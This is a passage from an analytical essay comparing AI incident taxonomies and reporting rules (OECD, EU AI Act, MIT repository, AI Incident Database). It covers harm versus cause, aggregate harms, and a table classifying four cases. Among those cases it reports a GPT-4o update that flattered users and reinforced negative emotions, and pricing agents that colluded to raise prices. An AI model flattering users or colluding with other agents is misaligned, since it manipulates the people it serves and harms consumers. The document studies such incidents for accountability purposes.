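In 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts harms into five types by how they affect people. Representational harms demean or stereotype groups, and allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms affect people's relationships, safety or well-being, and social system harms affect society as a whole.

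CSET's 2023 framework, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, identifies a harm by who suffered it, what they suffered and whether the harm can be linked to an AI system's behaviour. The taxonomy from AIAAIC, which maintains a public repository of incidents, also focuses on harms.

The best argument for this approach is that people usually have to notice a harm before they can find its cause. With the cost tool, researchers found the racial gap before they traced it to the label. If a database had required a cause or an intention for every entry, its editors would have had to leave the case out or guess during the period when a warning would have been most useful.

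Harm is also easier for outsiders to establish than intent. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. A reporter can confirm that police handcuffed the student without knowing what the school or the manufacturer expected. Hiding internal research can help a company get an incident labelled "unintentional", but the company gains nothing by hiding it if incidents are coded by harm.

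Critics can reply that prevention depends on the cause. Suppose three hospitals each overlook 50 sick patients who need extra care. At the first, a software bug deletes part of their records. At the second, the software predicts cost accurately, but nobody has compared its scores with patients' health. At the third, managers have seen that comparison and kept the software because it saves money. All three are allocative harms, but the first hospital needs a repair, the second needs software that predicts something other than cost, and the third may need pressure from a regulator.

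The child-related incidents provide some evidence for this reply. Of the 447 that involve sexualisation and sexual exploitation, malicious use was the main failure mode in 100, while 138 involved violations of contextual norms and 78 involved a failure to comply with rules. A government that saw only the type of harm might concentrate on catching malicious users, but catching all of them would address less than a quarter of these incidents. The failure codes are provisional, but they would have to be badly wrong for malicious use to account for most of the total.

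I think the reply gives a good reason to record causes, but not to make an entry depend on them. Most of the problems come from combining harm and cause in one label. A database can record the harm as soon as someone reports it and add a cause later, marked as known or potential.

### When harm exists only in aggregate

These schemes can classify a harm only after someone records it as an incident, which is difficult when no single event looks harmful. Suppose pricing software at two petrol stations adds 2 cents to every litre. A driver who buys 40 litres pays an extra 80 cents and probably never notices. Customers lose €40,000 over 50,000 such purchases, but no driver has much reason to complain.

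The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition of an AI incident in 2024 that covers harm from systems that meet their specifications. Like the definitions mentioned at the start, it doesn't require a malfunction. An incident can be an event, a circumstance or a series of events, and it can harm communities and property as well as individuals. The harm must have already happened, because the OECD classes an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard.

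An economist could show that harm had occurred in the petrol station case by comparing prices before and after both stations adopted the software. Harm from political hostility on a social media feed is harder to show. Experiments can show that a ranking changes the average user's feelings by a degree or two, but not which users it changed. A researcher could still treat the average shift as harm to a community, though a news report alone would rarely establish that harm.

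The databases allow for such harms but don't easily capture them. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook has a "systemic" category that includes harm existing only in aggregate. When a harm builds up over time, coders date the incident from the first harmful interaction identified in the reports. But they group articles about trends, and pages about a system in general, separately from reports of particular events. A lawsuit makes inclusion easier, because coders accept a harm alleged in court as a reported harm. One teenager's allegation that she lost sleep because of Instagram can therefore be recorded as an incident more easily than a small loss of sleep among millions of people.

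The incident counts may reflect this. Of the 988 coded incidents in the AI Incident Database, 40 (about 4%) fall into two of the seven risk categories, one covering people's interaction with AI and the other AI's social, economic and environmental effects. These two categories make up 26% of the risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository.

Jiao and colleagues, like Hoffmann, warn that reporting favours sudden events over gradual harms. The 4% therefore can't show that these predicted harms are rare, although many of them may not have happened.

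The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The phrase "incident or malfunctioning" in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident suggests that a system can cause one without malfunctioning, since "incident" would otherwise add nothing. Draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 interprets "indirectly" in the same definition broadly. It would cover harm to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a scan. That example involves an error, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies when a system accurately predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of medical need.

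The list of harms and the limits on who must report exclude more cases than the word "malfunctioning" does. The duty to report falls mainly on providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which generally don't include social media feeds or software that sets petrol prices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty. Reports go to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so they may not reach the databases.

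### Four cases under the main schemes

The table below shows how these schemes would classify four of the cases. An asterisk marks a classification that the AI Incident Database has published. I made the other entries by applying each scheme's rules to the facts described earlier. For the AI Act, I assumed that the system was in use in the EU and that the Act's duties were in force.

| Scheme | Engagement feed | Cost-based care | GPT-4o update | Pricing agents |
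|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT intent code | Unintentional at first, intentional once managers expected the harm | Unintentional* | Unintentional at launch | Depends on whether the firm expected higher prices |
| MIT risk type | Pollution of the information ecosystem | Unfair discrimination* | Overreliance and unsafe use, or harmful content | Multi-agent risks |
| Departure from intended function | No | No, if the function was to predict cost | Yes, judged by the Model Spec | No |
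| Allmendinger and colleagues' purpose code | Within purpose | Within purpose | Within purpose | Within purpose |
| Shelby and colleagues' type of harm | Social system | Allocative | Interpersonal | Allocative |
| OECD incident | Yes, if a study shows harm to a community | Yes | Yes, if it harmed someone | Probably, as harm to property |
| AI Act serious incident | Probably not | Possibly, if it breached equality law | Only if it led to harm on the Act's list | No |

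The purpose code is the easiest to apply, but it classifies every case the same way. The intent code separates the cases better, but several classifications depend on a date or on evidence from inside a company. OpenAI has said that the GPT-4o update reinforced negative emotions in ways that "were not intended", but that doesn't determine the MIT intent code, which depends on what the company expected. The flattery that remained in the restored version would count as intentional, because OpenAI already knew about it.

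The pricing agents fit least well. Slattery and colleagues accurately list collusion under multi-agent risks, but they place multi-agent risks in a category called "AI system safety, failures & limitations". Anyone who counted the incidents in that category to estimate how often AI systems fail would therefore include two programs that met their specifications.
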